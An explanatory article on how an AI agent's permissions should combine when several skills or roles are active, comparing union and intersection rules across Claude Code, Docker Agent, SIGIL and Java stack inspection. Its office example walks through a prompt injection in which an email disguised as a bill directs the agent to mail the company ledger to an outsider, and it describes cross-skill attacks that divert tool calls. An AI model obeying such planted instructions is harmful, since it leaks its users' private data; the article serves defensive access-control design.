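# How permissions should combine when an AI agent has several roles or skills active at once

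## What an agent's roles, skills and permissions are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, and other programs carry them out. Many agents take on several jobs in one session, with separate instructions and sometimes separate permissions for each. In a terminal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can load up to six packages of instructions with a single message. Each package may come with its own list of actions the agent is allowed or forbidden to take. When several lists apply at once, some rule has to combine them into one set, the agent's effective permissions.

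### The model proposes and the host decides

A language model produces only text, so it relies on the host, the application that runs it, to do things like open a file or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. The host checks the request against its rules and, if they allow the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request.

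A permission is a right to perform an operation on a resource, and software outside the model enforces it. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching call run without asking the user, an ask rule requires the user's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first. Developers who build their own agents on the same software can add checks that run before these rules, but Anthropic notes that the deny and ask rules still apply to a call that such a check has approved.

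Written instructions shape what the model tries to do, as Anthropic explains, but don't change what the host allows. A line in the prompt such as "never delete anything" may well make deletions rarer, but a deny rule stops a matching deletion command even when the model ignores that line.

Host rules also have gaps. A Claude Code rule about shell commands matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program when the command is written differently. For limits that must hold however a command is worded, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections the command can reach. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. The two are easy to confuse, which matters a good deal for skills.

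### Roles, personas, skills and sub-agents

A role is a named set of job permissions that a user or an agent can activate. An "accounts clerk" role, for example, might let whoever activates it read the company's ledger. A persona is a character or job that someone describes to the model in text, such as "you are a careful accounts clerk". A persona can have the same job title as a role, but it only affects what the model writes and attempts, and it carries no permission unless the host attaches one.

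Skills are mostly text as well. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out an open format in which a skill is a folder with a file of instructions, a name, a description and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions, which take up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, and loads the full instructions when it activates a skill. Only one field, `allowed-tools`, concerns permissions. The specification marks it as experimental and says that support varies between products, so a skill's declaration may be enforceable in one product but not in another.

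Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers to find out how hosts handle skills' permissions. They separate a skill's guidance from the host's decision about permissions. Mentioning a tool in a skill's instructions does not give the skill permission to use it. The host may consider the skill's formal declarations alongside rules set by the user, workspace and platform before it permits the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Scripts inside a skill are real code, and running them requires permission like any other action.

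A skill's instructions and permissions can also last for different lengths of time. In Claude Code, the instructions stay in the conversation once loaded, but the `allowed-tools` declaration lapses when the user sends the next message. A skill can therefore still influence the model after its declaration has lapsed. Any rule about "active" skills has to specify whether it means skills whose instructions are loaded or skills whose permissions are in force.

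A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for a side task. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sub-agents as having their own context (the text the model works from), system prompt and access to tools. The system prompt is only text, so it can't enforce limits the way the tool list can. If a developer writes a prompt for a "read-only reviewer" but sets no tool list, the sub-agent by default inherits most of the main conversation's tools, which can include the ones for editing files. The built-in Explore sub-agent lacks the Write and Edit tools because the host withholds them. Handing a task to a sub-agent is a form of delegation, which may pass on permissions along with the task.

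### Grants, pre-approvals, prohibitions and ceilings

A list of tools attached to a skill or role can mean four quite different things.

A grant adds something the agent otherwise lacks. For example, the `mcpServers` field can connect a Claude Code sub-agent to outside tool servers that are unavailable in the main conversation.

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` list is a pre-approval: it lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for saving code changes, which lists three commands of the version-control program git. The agent can run those three without asking during the user's current request, and it can still call every other tool under the usual settings. Listing only reading tools therefore doesn't make a skill read-only, despite what the name `allowed-tools` suggests. A pre-approval can also be far broader than the job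 requires. Xia and colleagues point out that an image-conversion skill for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can pre-approve the whole shell in order to run one script.

A pre-approval becomes more like a grant when the host cannot ask the user. Claude Code skills may contain shell commands that the host runs while it loads the skill, before the model sees the text. The host never prompts the user at that point. In most modes, it abandons the skill if a command lacks approval, which an entry in `allowed-tools` can supply. Here the pre-approval determines whether the command runs at all, although deny and ask rules still override it.

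A prohibition takes something away. The `disallowed-tools` field removes the listed tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message.

A ceiling limits what other rules can grant but grants nothing itself. The `tools` field of a Claude Code sub-agent works this way. The sub-agent gets only the listed tools that were already in its pool, so listing a tool that the host has removed does not restore it.

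The distinction matters when two lists are combined, because a rule that looks sensible for one kind of list can be quite wrong for the other. If a tool is missing from a list of pre-approvals, the user may be asked an extra question, but if it is missing from a ceiling, the agent can't use it. Merging two lists of pre-approvals therefore mainly saves the user some clicks, while merging two ceilings can give the agent a combination of tools that neither would have allowed alone.

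### Permission and authority

Permissions also understate what an agent can do. Authority is everything an agent can bring about, directly or by getting other programs to act for it. Alan Karp gave an example in a mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) opened under the title *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds the text of a website's home page. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file using its own permission and shows the visitor its contents. The visitor therefore has the authority to see the contents but no permission to read the file. An owner who looked only at the permissions might conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

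David Nicol started the discussion because "permission" and "authority" are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. He suggested that permission is what a policy approves and authority is what the machinery makes possible. Karp objected that this misses his distinction. For him, permission is the ability to call on another program, and authority covers the effects of the call. If that program changes its behaviour, the caller's authority changes but its permission does not. The concepts come from earlier work by the computer scientist Mark Miller. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both for a small programming language, with separate bounds for current and eventual permission and authority.

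An agent's authority can be much wider than its permissions. An agent with no permission to send email may have permission to start a sub-agent that can, and so has the authority to send email. General-purpose tools have the same effect. A developer may restrict Claude Code's web-fetching tool to one site, but Anthropic warns that the agent can still reach any address if it can run shell commands freely. Rules for combining permissions act on the list of tools, but any harm comes from what the agent has the authority to do.

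### Least privilege

The usual standard for judging a set of permissions is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. They described privileges as belonging to a principal, the entity that a system holds accountable for what happens. With agents, the principal is the person, program or agent on whose behalf the host judges a request.

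The principle is hard to apply because somebody has to know what the job requires. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that programmers commonly grant too much authority so that their programs will work. It adds that security specialists who treat protection as a separate matter can't correct this, because they don't know how little authority the programs need.

How much permission a skill should have depends on the user's request as well as on the skill. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as over-privileged if the request does not permit it or if the task would succeed without it. In one case, a user asks a published skill for tracking hours of concentrated work to graph the past seven days. The skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect details of the user's machine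 and command history for transmission. The graph requires none of this. Another skill analyses code repositories, and sending its report out is legitimate when the user has asked for that but excessive when the user wanted a local summary.

Wu and colleagues found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of the 68,312 skills they examined, or just under 10%. This count includes skills with careless instructions from honest developers as well as malicious skills. It suggests that a skill's instructions are a poor guide to how much it should be allowed to do.

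### Prompt injection

An attacker can also exploit an honestly written skill through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document, so that the model follows them. This works because a language model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and the email as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. The attacker needs no account on the system and no permission from the host, because the agent already has permissions and the attacker only has to influence how the model uses them. Once the model has requested a tool, an ordinary permission rule checks the tool and its inputs, which may not show whether the request originated with the user or the email.

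### An agent with two skills

An agent that does office work for a small company might have two skills. Its invoice skill checks emailed bills against the ledger, so it has the permissions {read_mail, read_ledger}. Its supplier-update skill looks up payments in the ledger and writes to suppliers about them, so it has {read_ledger, send_mail}. In this example, the host treats each set as complete, so it blocks any tool outside the effective permissions and runs any tool inside them without asking the user. Each skill has exactly the tools its job needs, so least privilege seems to hold.

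Now the user activates both skills. Under the union rule, the host allows a tool if at least one active skill allows it. Under the intersection rule, the host allows a tool only if every active skill allows it.

| Tool | Invoice skill | Supplier-update skill | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | yes | no | yes | no |
| read_ledger | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| send_mail | no | yes | yes | no |

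Suppose an outsider sends the company an email that looks like a bill but contains an instruction to send the ledger's contents to the outsider's address. Under the union rule, the agent opens the email with read_mail, which the invoice skill allows. If the model follows the instruction, it then calls read_ledger, which both skills allow, and send_mail, which the supplier-update skill allows. The host finds a permission for each of the three calls, so the ledger's contents are sent to the outsider. The model might ignore the instruction, but no other safeguard would prevent the leak.

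This could happen only because both skills were active. The invoice skill let the agent read the hostile email and the ledger but not send anything. The agent could send mail using the supplier-update skill, but it would never have opened the hostile message with that skill alone.

The intersection rule leaves the agent with only {read_ledger}. The ledger stays inside the company because the agent can't read the hostile email or send a reply. But the agent can't read genuine bills either, so it has nothing to check for the invoice job. For the supplier job, it can look up a payment but can't tell the supplier about it.

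The user wanted both jobs done and the ledger kept private. What rule for combining the two skills' permissions would give the user both?

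## Adding together what each role or skill allows

Under the union rule, the office agent can do both jobs, but only the model's judgement keeps the ledger private. This is still the standard rule for people who hold several roles in an organisation's computer system. It works better for people's roles than for skills, largely because of who writes the permission lists and who switches them on.

Write P(r) for the permissions of a role or skill r, and active(s) for the roles or skills active in a session s. The effective permissions E(s) are then:

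E(s) = ⋃ P(r), for every r in active(s)

The order in which the user activates the roles or skills makes no difference.

### Roles and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out this rule formally. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as pharmacist, and assigns people to the job. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes one assignment instead of a long list of permissions. Computer systems had used roles since the 1970s, but developers disagreed about what the term covered, so the paper proposed a family of reference models.

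The base model of role-based access control has users, roles, permissions and sessions. One table assigns users to roles, and another assigns permissions to roles. Each session has a single user, who activates some or all of their roles. The session then has the union of the active roles' permissions.

Belonging to a role gives a person no permissions until they activate it. Someone with a powerful role can leave it off for ordinary work and turn it on when a task needs it. They can also open two sessions in separate windows, each with different roles active. Sandhu and colleagues say this supports least privilege, because the union includes permissions only from active roles.

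The model also keeps the union simple by making every permission positive. A role can include "may send mail" but never "may not send mail", so two roles cannot contradict each other. Sandhu and colleagues treat denials as separate constraints on the system.

According to NIST, the US standards institute, this framework merged with an earlier NIST model in 2000 and became a national standard in 2004. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2003), a draft of that standard, includes role activation in the core that every conforming system must provide. Role hierarchies are optional, as are rules that forbid certain pairs of roles.

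In a hierarchy, a senior role acquires the permissions of the roles below it. If "accounts manager" is senior to "accounts clerk", a person who activates the manager role also gets everything a clerk may do, so the union includes the permissions of the active roles and all their juniors. This saves administrators from listing the clerk's permissions twice, but activating one role can grant a large set of permissions, even if the manager only needs to approve a single payment. In the Agent Skills format, none of the six fields lets one skill inherit from another.

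### Two stacked skills in Claude Code

Suppose the office's two skills are Claude Code skills, each listing its tools in `allowed-tools`, and the user types both skill names at the start of one message. As Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains, Claude Code loads both skills and passes any remaining text to each. This works only at the terminal prompt. If a program sends the same message through Anthropic's developer kit, Claude Code loads only the first skill and treats the second skill's name as part of the first skill's input. The same message can therefore activate different permissions depending on how it is sent.

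Anthropic describes what each skill's list does but not how two lists combine. The likely answer follows from when a list lapses. A pre-approval ends when the user sends the next message, and both skills arrived in the same message, so both lists should be in force together. Let T be the tools available at the start and L the ones that the user's settings already let run without a question. The skills' pre-approvals are A₁ and A₂, and the tools they remove through `disallowed-tools` are D₁ and D₂. By inference, two stacked skills yield:

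- available tools: T − (D₁ ∪ D₂)
- tools that run without a question: the available tools that are also in L ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂, except where a deny or ask rule applies

If one skill pre-approves a tool that another removes, the tool should be unavailable, because pre-approval only lets the agent use a tool it already has without asking the user. Claude Code therefore seems to add together the pre-approvals from all active skills, but if any skill removes a tool, it is removed for all of them.

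In the previous section's example, the host blocked every tool outside the effective permissions. Claude Code instead lets the agent call send_mail with only the invoice skill active, but asks the user first unless their settings already cover the call. When both skills are active, send_mail is pre-approved, so the email goes out without a question and the user loses the one chance to notice that the ledger is going to a stranger.

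The parts of a skill also expire at different times:

| Part of the skill | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Rest of the conversation, though a long conversation may lose some |
| `allowed-tools` | Until the user's next message |
| `disallowed-tools` | Until the user's next message |
| Hooks (commands that run automatically at set events) | Rest of the session |

When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code summarises it and then restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill it has used, up to 25,000 tokens in total. It starts with the most recently used skill, so it may leave out those used earlier. No other documented behaviour removes a skill's instructions from the conversation.

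This matters for the union rule because two skills can interact without being active in the same message. Suppose the user runs the invoice skill in the morning and the supplier-update skill in the afternoon of the same session. The send_mail tool is pre-approved for the afternoon message, while the invoice skill's instructions are probably still in the conversation, along with any hostile email the agent opened that morning. A host that combines only the lists in force at that moment would have just the supplier-update skill's list and nothing to combine it with.

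In the base model of Sandhu and colleagues, only the user chooses which roles are active, but Claude can also activate skills itself. It can invoke a skill when the skill's description fits the task, and the skill's `allowed-tools` then takes effect for the rest of that turn. Claude can therefore add to the set of pre-approved tools partway through a task, when it may already have read hostile text. A skill's author can prevent Claude from invoking it by setting `disable-model-invocation`, which Anthropic recommends for skills with side effects, such as deploying software. Users can also write rules that allow or deny particular skills.

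### The same field in other products

The Agent Skills specification, which defines the experimental `allowed-tools` field, gives no rule for combining the permissions of two active skills. Willison (2025), a software developer, described the specification as "quite heavily under-specified". The specification also has no field for removing tools. Anthropic added its own, `disallowed-tools`, but a skill that includes it fails to upload to Anthropic's web application, so a portable skill can pre-approve tools but not remove them.

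Products interpret the field in incompatible ways. In Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, listed tools run without confirmation, and the user has to approve the others. Vibe Code, a coding agent, reads the field but doesn't use it. Mistral's *Skills* says that users who want to limit a skill should restrict the agent's own tools instead.

Xia and colleagues tested a third product, LangChain's Deep Agents, using a skill with a script that could produce a small report but could also overwrite a protected file. They ran the same commands with `allowed-tools` set to the shell, set to a file-reading tool, or left out. A scripted stand-in for the model proposed identical actions each time, so any difference would have come from the host, but they found none. The declaration appeared in the model's prompt, but the shell could overwrite the protected file even when the skill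 listed only file reading. When the researchers required approval for shell commands, listing the shell in `allowed-tools` did not remove that requirement.

Xia and colleagues also compared the documentation of eight agent systems. Claude Code, Copilot's command-line agent and Aeon recognise skills' permission declarations. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw use narrower information from skills, such as which environment variables they need. For OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft Agent Framework and Snowflake Cortex Agents, they found host controls but no documented way for a skill's declaration to affect them. They chose the eight systems for variety, so the proportions may not hold for agent products in general.

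Other hosts treat the list as a limit. In IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, the agent matches the user's request to a skill's description and loads that skill. IBM says the agent can then use only the skill's listed tools, plus any the developer attached to the agent itself, which stay available throughout. In IBM's example, an agent has one skill for checking stock and another for placing orders, and a user asks whether a product is running low and needs reordering. The agent can call the stock-checking tool and a general customer-lookup tool, but it cannot see or call the two ordering tools. IBM's design also keeps the ordering skill's instructions out of the model's context, which limits what each skill's text can influence.

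Docker Agent applies `allowed-tools` only to skills that run in a separate sub-agent. Docker's *Skills* explains that such a skill normally inherits all the parent agent's tools, and that `allowed-tools` hides any inherited tool not on the list. A second field, `toolsets`, adds tools that bypass this filter. If the parent has tools P, the list is A and the additions are X, the sub-agent gets (P ∩ A) ∪ X. The field has a different effect in Claude Code, although Docker calls the two compatible. A Claude Code author may list three tools only to spare the user permission prompts, but in Docker the same list would remove every other inherited tool from the skill.

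The clearest example of the union rule is SkillGuard, an optional plugin for CMDC, a toolkit for building agents in the Elixir programming language. SkillGuard combines the tool lists of all active skills and blocks calls to any tool not on the combined list. In the code example, one skill lists read and write and the other lists grep, a text-search tool, so the agent may use all three. The plugin uses the union rather than the intersection because a user who activates a skill would expect its tools to become available.

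Less intuitively, SkillGuard stops restricting tools altogether if any active skill has no list. A user could lift the limits on two carefully limited skills just by adding a harmless writing guide with no list. The plugin also allows every tool when no skill is active, so activating a first skill usually reduces the available tools, and activating a second usually restores some of them.

If the office installed its two skills in each of these products, a call to send_mail would have the following results, assuming that the user's other settings neither allow nor block it:

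| Host | Only the invoice skill active | Both skills active |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks the user | Runs without asking (inferred) |
| Copilot command line | Asks the user | Runs without asking (inferred) |
| Vibe Code, Deep Agents | List has no effect | Lists have no effect |
| watsonx Orchestrate | Blocked | Runs only if the request matched the supplier-update skill |
| Docker Agent, separate sub-agents | Blocked in the invoice sub-agent | Runs only in the supplier-update sub-agent (inferred) |
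| CMDC with SkillGuard | Blocked | Runs |

A company that tested the two skills in one product would learn little about how safe they were in another.

### The case for adding permissions

Some tasks need more than one skill. A user might ask the office agent to check a bill against the ledger and tell the supplier when to expect payment. That takes all three tools, but neither skill lists them all. Keeping the lists separate can stop an agent from finishing a task. In IBM's example, the agent concludes that the product has 0.6 days of stock left and recommends ordering 170 units, but it can't place the order in that run because the ordering tools belong to the other skill.

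The union rule also lets people write skills without knowing which others exist. Since P(1) is always contained in P(1) ∪ P(2), a skill that has the tools it needs when used alone will still have them when the user adds another. Under the intersection rule, a newly installed skill could disable one that already worked, and the user might struggle to find out why. The union's guarantee covers only tools, since two skills can still give the model conflicting instructions. It also fails once skills can include prohibitions, as they can in Claude Code.

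The union is also easy to explain. An administrator who wants to know why an agent may send mail only has to find an active skill that lists send_mail.

### Whose instructions use the permissions

These advantages hold for roles too, but role-based access control relies on human decisions that skills often lack. In the base model of Sandhu and colleagues, a single security officer decides which permissions each role has. A person who activates two roles already belongs to both, so the organisation has trusted that person with both jobs. A skill's author, however, usually writes both its list of tools and the instructions the model will follow. When the host merges lists from two authors, each author's instructions can steer the model's use of tools that the user accepted for the other author's skill.

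As with prompt injection, an ordinary permission check does not show which text led to the request, and logs help only a little. Xia and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex can be set up to record each permission decision along with the skills involved in the run. They point out that these records show an association but don't establish that a skill caused the action.

Under a union, a tool pre-approved by one active skill is pre-approved for all of them. GitHub warns that pre-approving the shell can let hostile skills or prompt injections run arbitrary commands. With several skills active, the hostile text can come from a skill other than the one that listed the shell. For example, a careful author may list only a tool for reading files, but if the user also activates a skill that lists the shell, the careful skill's instructions and any document it opens can influence shell commands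 that run without asking the user.

The overly broad list may come from someone the user has never dealt with. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, it applies the `allowed-tools` of a skill stored in a code repository even if the user has never marked the folder as trusted. Anthropic advises users to review these lists before running Claude Code there. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills, so only centrally managed rules can pre-approve a tool.

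The risk grows with the number of skills. Wu and colleagues found that just under 10% of the skills in the collection they studied were over-privileged. If a user picked skills from it at random, the chance of getting at least one over-privileged skill would be about 18% with two skills and 46% with six, the most that Claude Code loads from one message. Users don't choose at random, so these figures are only illustrative, but under the union rule one over-privileged skill is enough to expose every tool that the other skills brought in.

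Docker Agent lets outside authors restrict the tools a sub-agent inherits but not add to them. When a skill comes from a remote source such as a GitHub repository, Docker Agent ignores its `toolsets` field but still applies its `allowed-tools` list. With these skills, the sub-agent gets only the tools that both the parent agent and the skill's list allow, rather than the union.

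## Allowing only what every active role or skill allows

The intersection rule extends Docker Agent's restriction on remote skills to every active skill, whoever wrote it:

E(s) = ⋂ P(r), for every r in active(s)

Each extra skill can shrink the effective permissions but never add to them. In the office example, this rule kept the ledger private but left the agent unable to finish either job. A usable version needs a way for the agent to regain lost permissions.

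### SIGIL's common permissions

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system for auditing, storing and loading skills. Developers submit each skill with a permission manifest, a structured declaration of what the skill is meant to do. At least five auditors review each submission, and a tamper-evident registry stores the skills they approve. When a user needs a skill, a loader program fetches it, checks that it hasn't changed since the audit, and works out its permissions before passing its text to the model.

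The manifest of skill i lists its tools Tᵢ, the data it may touch Dᵢ, and bounds on its behaviour Bᵢ. If a request needs only one skill, the loader checks that the skill's tools and data fall within what the user is entitled to. If they don't, it asks the user for further authorization or stops. If the request needs several skills, the loader first works out what their manifests have in common:

- T∩ = T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ
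- D∩ = D₁ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ
- B∩ = B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ (every skill's bounds apply at once)

Shen and colleagues call the result a permission envelope. The agent may use anything inside it without a further question, as long as it also lies within the user's own limits. The loader then collects the tools that some manifests list and others don't:

TΔ = (T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ) − T∩

It does the same for data. These leftovers need the user's explicit authorization, so SIGIL withholds them by default but doesn't rule them out.

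The office example needs a few invented details to fill in the manifests:

| | Invoice skill | Supplier-update skill | Common envelope | Needs authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | read_mail, read_ledger | read_ledger, send_mail | read_ledger | read_mail, send_mail |
| Data | inbox, ledger | ledger, supplier addresses | ledger | inbox, supplier addresses |
| Bounds | never alter the ledger | write only to known suppliers | both bounds | |

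The agent can now do both jobs if the user approves two tools. The user will surely let it read the bill, since the job requires it, so the agent will still open the hostile email. If the model follows the instruction inside, it has to ask before it sends anything. The user can stop the leak if they see the recipient and the text, but if they see only the tool's name, they may well approve because they were expecting a message to go to a supplier. If one approval of send_mail lasts for the rest of the request, the agent can then send more mail without asking, as it could under the union rule.

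### Whether anything enforces the envelope

Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on cross-skill attacks, in which skills that look harmless individually cause harm together. One version of their paper describes ten synthetic scenarios, including a skill that copies another's name to get selected, a skill that plants instructions to divert later tool calls, and skills whose combined permissions are dangerous. SIGIL scored 90.2%. Another version, with a larger collection of skills, reports the same figure as mitigation.

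The score is hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues mention one missed case, but one miss in ten would give 90.0%, so the percentage must count something other than scenarios. Even nine successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The missed attack used only permissions that both the manifests and the user allowed, and no intersection can stop such an attack. The evaluation's four research questions cover attacks, overhead, audit methods and the auditors' incentives, but not how often SIGIL interrupted legitimate work that used two skills.

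A more basic doubt is whether the host enforces the envelope at all. Skills can reach the model only through the loader, which rejects any that someone has altered. But the loader delivers the envelope by inserting it into the model's context along with the skills' text, and Shen and colleagues describe no component that then compares each tool call with the envelope. As described, the design relies on the model to follow the envelope's rules about which tools it may use freely and which need authorization. This fits poorly with their threat model, in which language models are untrusted and liable to obey poisoned descriptions.

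The SIGIL paper does present its system as a complement to runtime defences that restrict tool calls, so a full deployment could supply the missing check. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes ClosureBound, which adds an enforcement point after SIGIL's verified loading. A host with rules like Claude Code's could already enforce the tool limits by turning T∩ into allow rules and TΔ into ask rules, and denying everything else. Behaviour bounds are harder to enforce. The host can check a bound such as "write only to known suppliers" if it has the list of addresses, but a bound in loose prose would still depend on the model.

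### Stack inspection in Java

The idea of intersecting permissions is much older than agent skills. In the 1990s, web browsers began to run Java programs from strangers' sites alongside the browser's own trusted code. A stranger's program might have no permission to delete files, but it could call a trusted library that had that permission. Java's designers dealt with this by checking the whole call stack, the list of calls that have started but not yet finished.

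Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, set out the procedure. Before a dangerous operation, Java goes through the stack from the newest call to the oldest and examines the code behind each call:

1. If the local policy forbids this code to use the resource, Java refuses the operation.
2. If the code has asserted its own privilege for the resource, Java allows the operation and looks no further.
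3. If the code has switched that privilege off, Java refuses.
4. Otherwise Java moves on to the next call.

If the search reached the end of the stack without a decision, Netscape's version refused the operation, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed it.

Apart from the second step, this is the intersection rule applied to all the code currently waiting for a result. The second step exists because a library often has to do something its caller isn't allowed to do. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses Java to get the local time. Java has to read its time-zone file even if the program has no permission to read files, so the time library asserts its own permission for that step. Code can assert only a privilege that the policy already gives it, and the assertion ends when the call returns.

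### Code that has already finished

Stack inspection overlooks code that has returned and left the stack. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) gives the example of a trusted program that asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. If the plug-in returns the name of the password file, Java allows the deletion because only trusted code is on the stack when it checks permissions. The plug-in can therefore get the password file deleted without having permission to delete anything.

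Their remedy, history-based access control, takes account of all the code that has run so far. Each piece of code c has static rights S(c), which the system sets when it loads the code, usually according to where the code came from. The system also keeps a set of current rights C. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates that set:

C ← C ∩ S(c)

C doesn't change when the plug-in returns, so the trusted program no longer has the right to delete files and the deletion fails. The programmer of the trusted program doesn't have to foresee the problem.

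If rights could only shrink, most programs would soon be unable to continue, so Abadi and Fournet describe two patterns that let code restore them deliberately. With Grant, trusted code that runs after less trusted code checks the situation, raises its rights for one block of work, and then gives up the extra rights. With Accept, trusted code saves its current rights, runs the untrusted code, checks the result, and restores some or all of the rights it lost. If the untrusted code ends in an unhandled error, Accept restores nothing. In both patterns, code can never exceed its own static rights, and whoever wrote the restoring step is responsible for checking properly.

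Under the calling convention Abadi and Fournet propose, history-based control never grants more rights than stack inspection does, given the same static rights. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) call history-based control safe but note that it may stop authorized code from running.

### Which of the two suits an agent

A skill's text stays in the agent's context after the skill's job is done, much as a plug-in's results can stay in a program after the plug-in has finished running. The host should therefore intersect the permissions of everything the agent has read in the conversation, including skills it is no longer using.

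SIGIL's formulas cover only the skills loaded for the same user request. If the user ran the invoice skill in the morning and the supplier-update skill in the afternoon, SIGIL would load only the supplier-update skill for the afternoon request, and the envelope would be that skill's manifest, which includes send_mail. A history-based host would also count the invoice skill, so the agent would have to ask before sending mail.

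A skill's text outlasts the grants that came with it, so a history-based host has to keep its own record of what the agent has read. The host should keep a skill in that record even after it summarizes the conversation and removes the skill's text. The model had read the skill when it wrote the summary, so the skill may still influence the agent through that summary.

The host also needs something like Accept, and the model can't do the checking because the suspect text can also influence its verdict. In SIGIL, the user does this by authorizing the leftover permissions. A program could do it in narrow cases. For example, the host might run the invoice skill in a separate context, let it return only an invoice number and an amount, and check that both have the right format. The main agent could then keep its full permissions, because very little of the email's influence can pass through two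 short numbers. The host would still have to check that the invoice and amount were genuine.

The comparison with Java doesn't hold for data. Abadi and Fournet's method tracks which code has run but not which data it used, and they describe it as a practical approximation to tracking information itself. That's a reasonable compromise for ordinary programs, where an email is data and can't direct what the program does. With a language model, an email can direct the agent just as a skill's instructions do, so a host that records only skills will miss much of what influences the agent.

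### The argument for the intersection

The case for keeping only common permissions rests on three premises:

1. Once a skill's text is in the context, it can influence any later tool call.
2. The host can't tell which text prompted a particular call.
3. No author should gain, through someone else's manifest, a permission that their own skill's manifest lacks.

Suppose the agent asks to use permission p. By the first two premises, the host can't rule out any of the loaded skills as the source of the request. By the third, p must be in the source skill's manifest. The host should therefore allow p without a further check only if p is in the intersection of all the loaded skills' manifests.

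The first premise, that any active skill can influence any call, is well supported. Shen and colleagues treat it as the root of most attacks through skills. But it doesn't follow that every skill influences every call, or even most of them. The intersection guards against the worst case, but it limits what the agent can do for the user on every call, including the many when the skills are harmless.

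The second premise is true of today's hosts, whose logs don't establish which skill caused an action, but it could become false. If a host could reliably trace a request to the texts that caused it, the host would need to intersect only those texts' permissions, and an irrelevant skill wouldn't restrict the request.

The third premise depends on who wrote the skills. It makes sense if a stranger wrote the invoice skill, since a company that let a stranger's skill read its bills hasn't agreed to let the stranger send mail. But if the company's own accounts department wrote both skills, the department already controls the supplier-update skill and gains nothing by reaching send_mail through the invoice skill. The intersection still stops the two skills from combining their permissions, although the premise gives no reason to do so in this case.

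Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the other permissions are unsafe by default, not that the common ones are safe. Two mail skills might both list read_mail and send_mail. The intersection would then keep both tools, and a hostile email could trick the agent into using them.

### Specialised skills share few tools

The main objection is that well-written skills have few tools in common. Under least privilege, each author lists only the tools the skill needs, and skills for different jobs need different tools. As a rough illustration, suppose a host has 20 tools and each skill lists five of them at random. On average, two skills would share 1.25 tools, three would share about 0.3, and six would share about 0.005. Real skills overlap more than this, since many need to read files, but the number of shared tools still falls quickly as more skills become active.

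A skill that contains only advice causes a worse problem. If a writing guide's manifest lists no tools, the intersection is empty, and under SIGIL every tool call would then need the user's authorization. The CMDC plugin SkillGuard has the opposite fault, because adding a skill with no tool list removes the limits from all the others. Neither result reflects how dangerous a writing guide is.

SIGIL asks the user to approve the call, which is better than blocking the tool outright. But a user who has to approve nearly every call will probably stop reading the requests, and then the authorization step won't protect them.

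Java's history suggests that people grant too many permissions when an intersection blocks their programs. The Security Manager was the part of Java that made these checks. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 411* (2021), an OpenJDK proposal to retire it, explains that if a library needed to read a file, every program that called it needed that permission too, even if the program itself never read files. A library's developer could avoid this by asserting the library's own permission, but most developers had little interest in learning to do that safely. It was often easiest to grant a program all permissions. Few applications ever turned the checks on, and according to the proposal, most of those that did "blindly grant all permissions to their code".

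Java's own libraries also needed many exceptions. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,200 methods that had to raise their privileges when the Security Manager was on, and Java's developers had to review every change to those methods. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager.

Besides the intersection rule, OpenJDK blames slow checks and the disappearance of the web programs that the Security Manager was built for. Speed should matter less for agents. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, SIGIL's loader took 86 milliseconds on average to handle 15 skills. Java programs also failed when they lacked a permission, whereas an agent can stop and ask for it. But the temptation to grant too much remains. Under an intersection, a skill with a long manifest causes fewer interruptions when users combine it with others, so skill authors have a reason to list tools they don't need. Auditors could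 reject padded manifests, but when Shen and colleagues used a manifest-based method alone, it wrongly flagged 186 of 300 harmless skills.

### A statement of need or a limit of trust

Much of this trouble comes from reading a skill's tool list in two ways. The invoice skill's manifest doesn't include send_mail, which may mean that the skill doesn't need the tool or that its author shouldn't be able to influence outgoing mail. The author is best placed to say what the skill needs, but someone else has to set the limits on how far the author is trusted.

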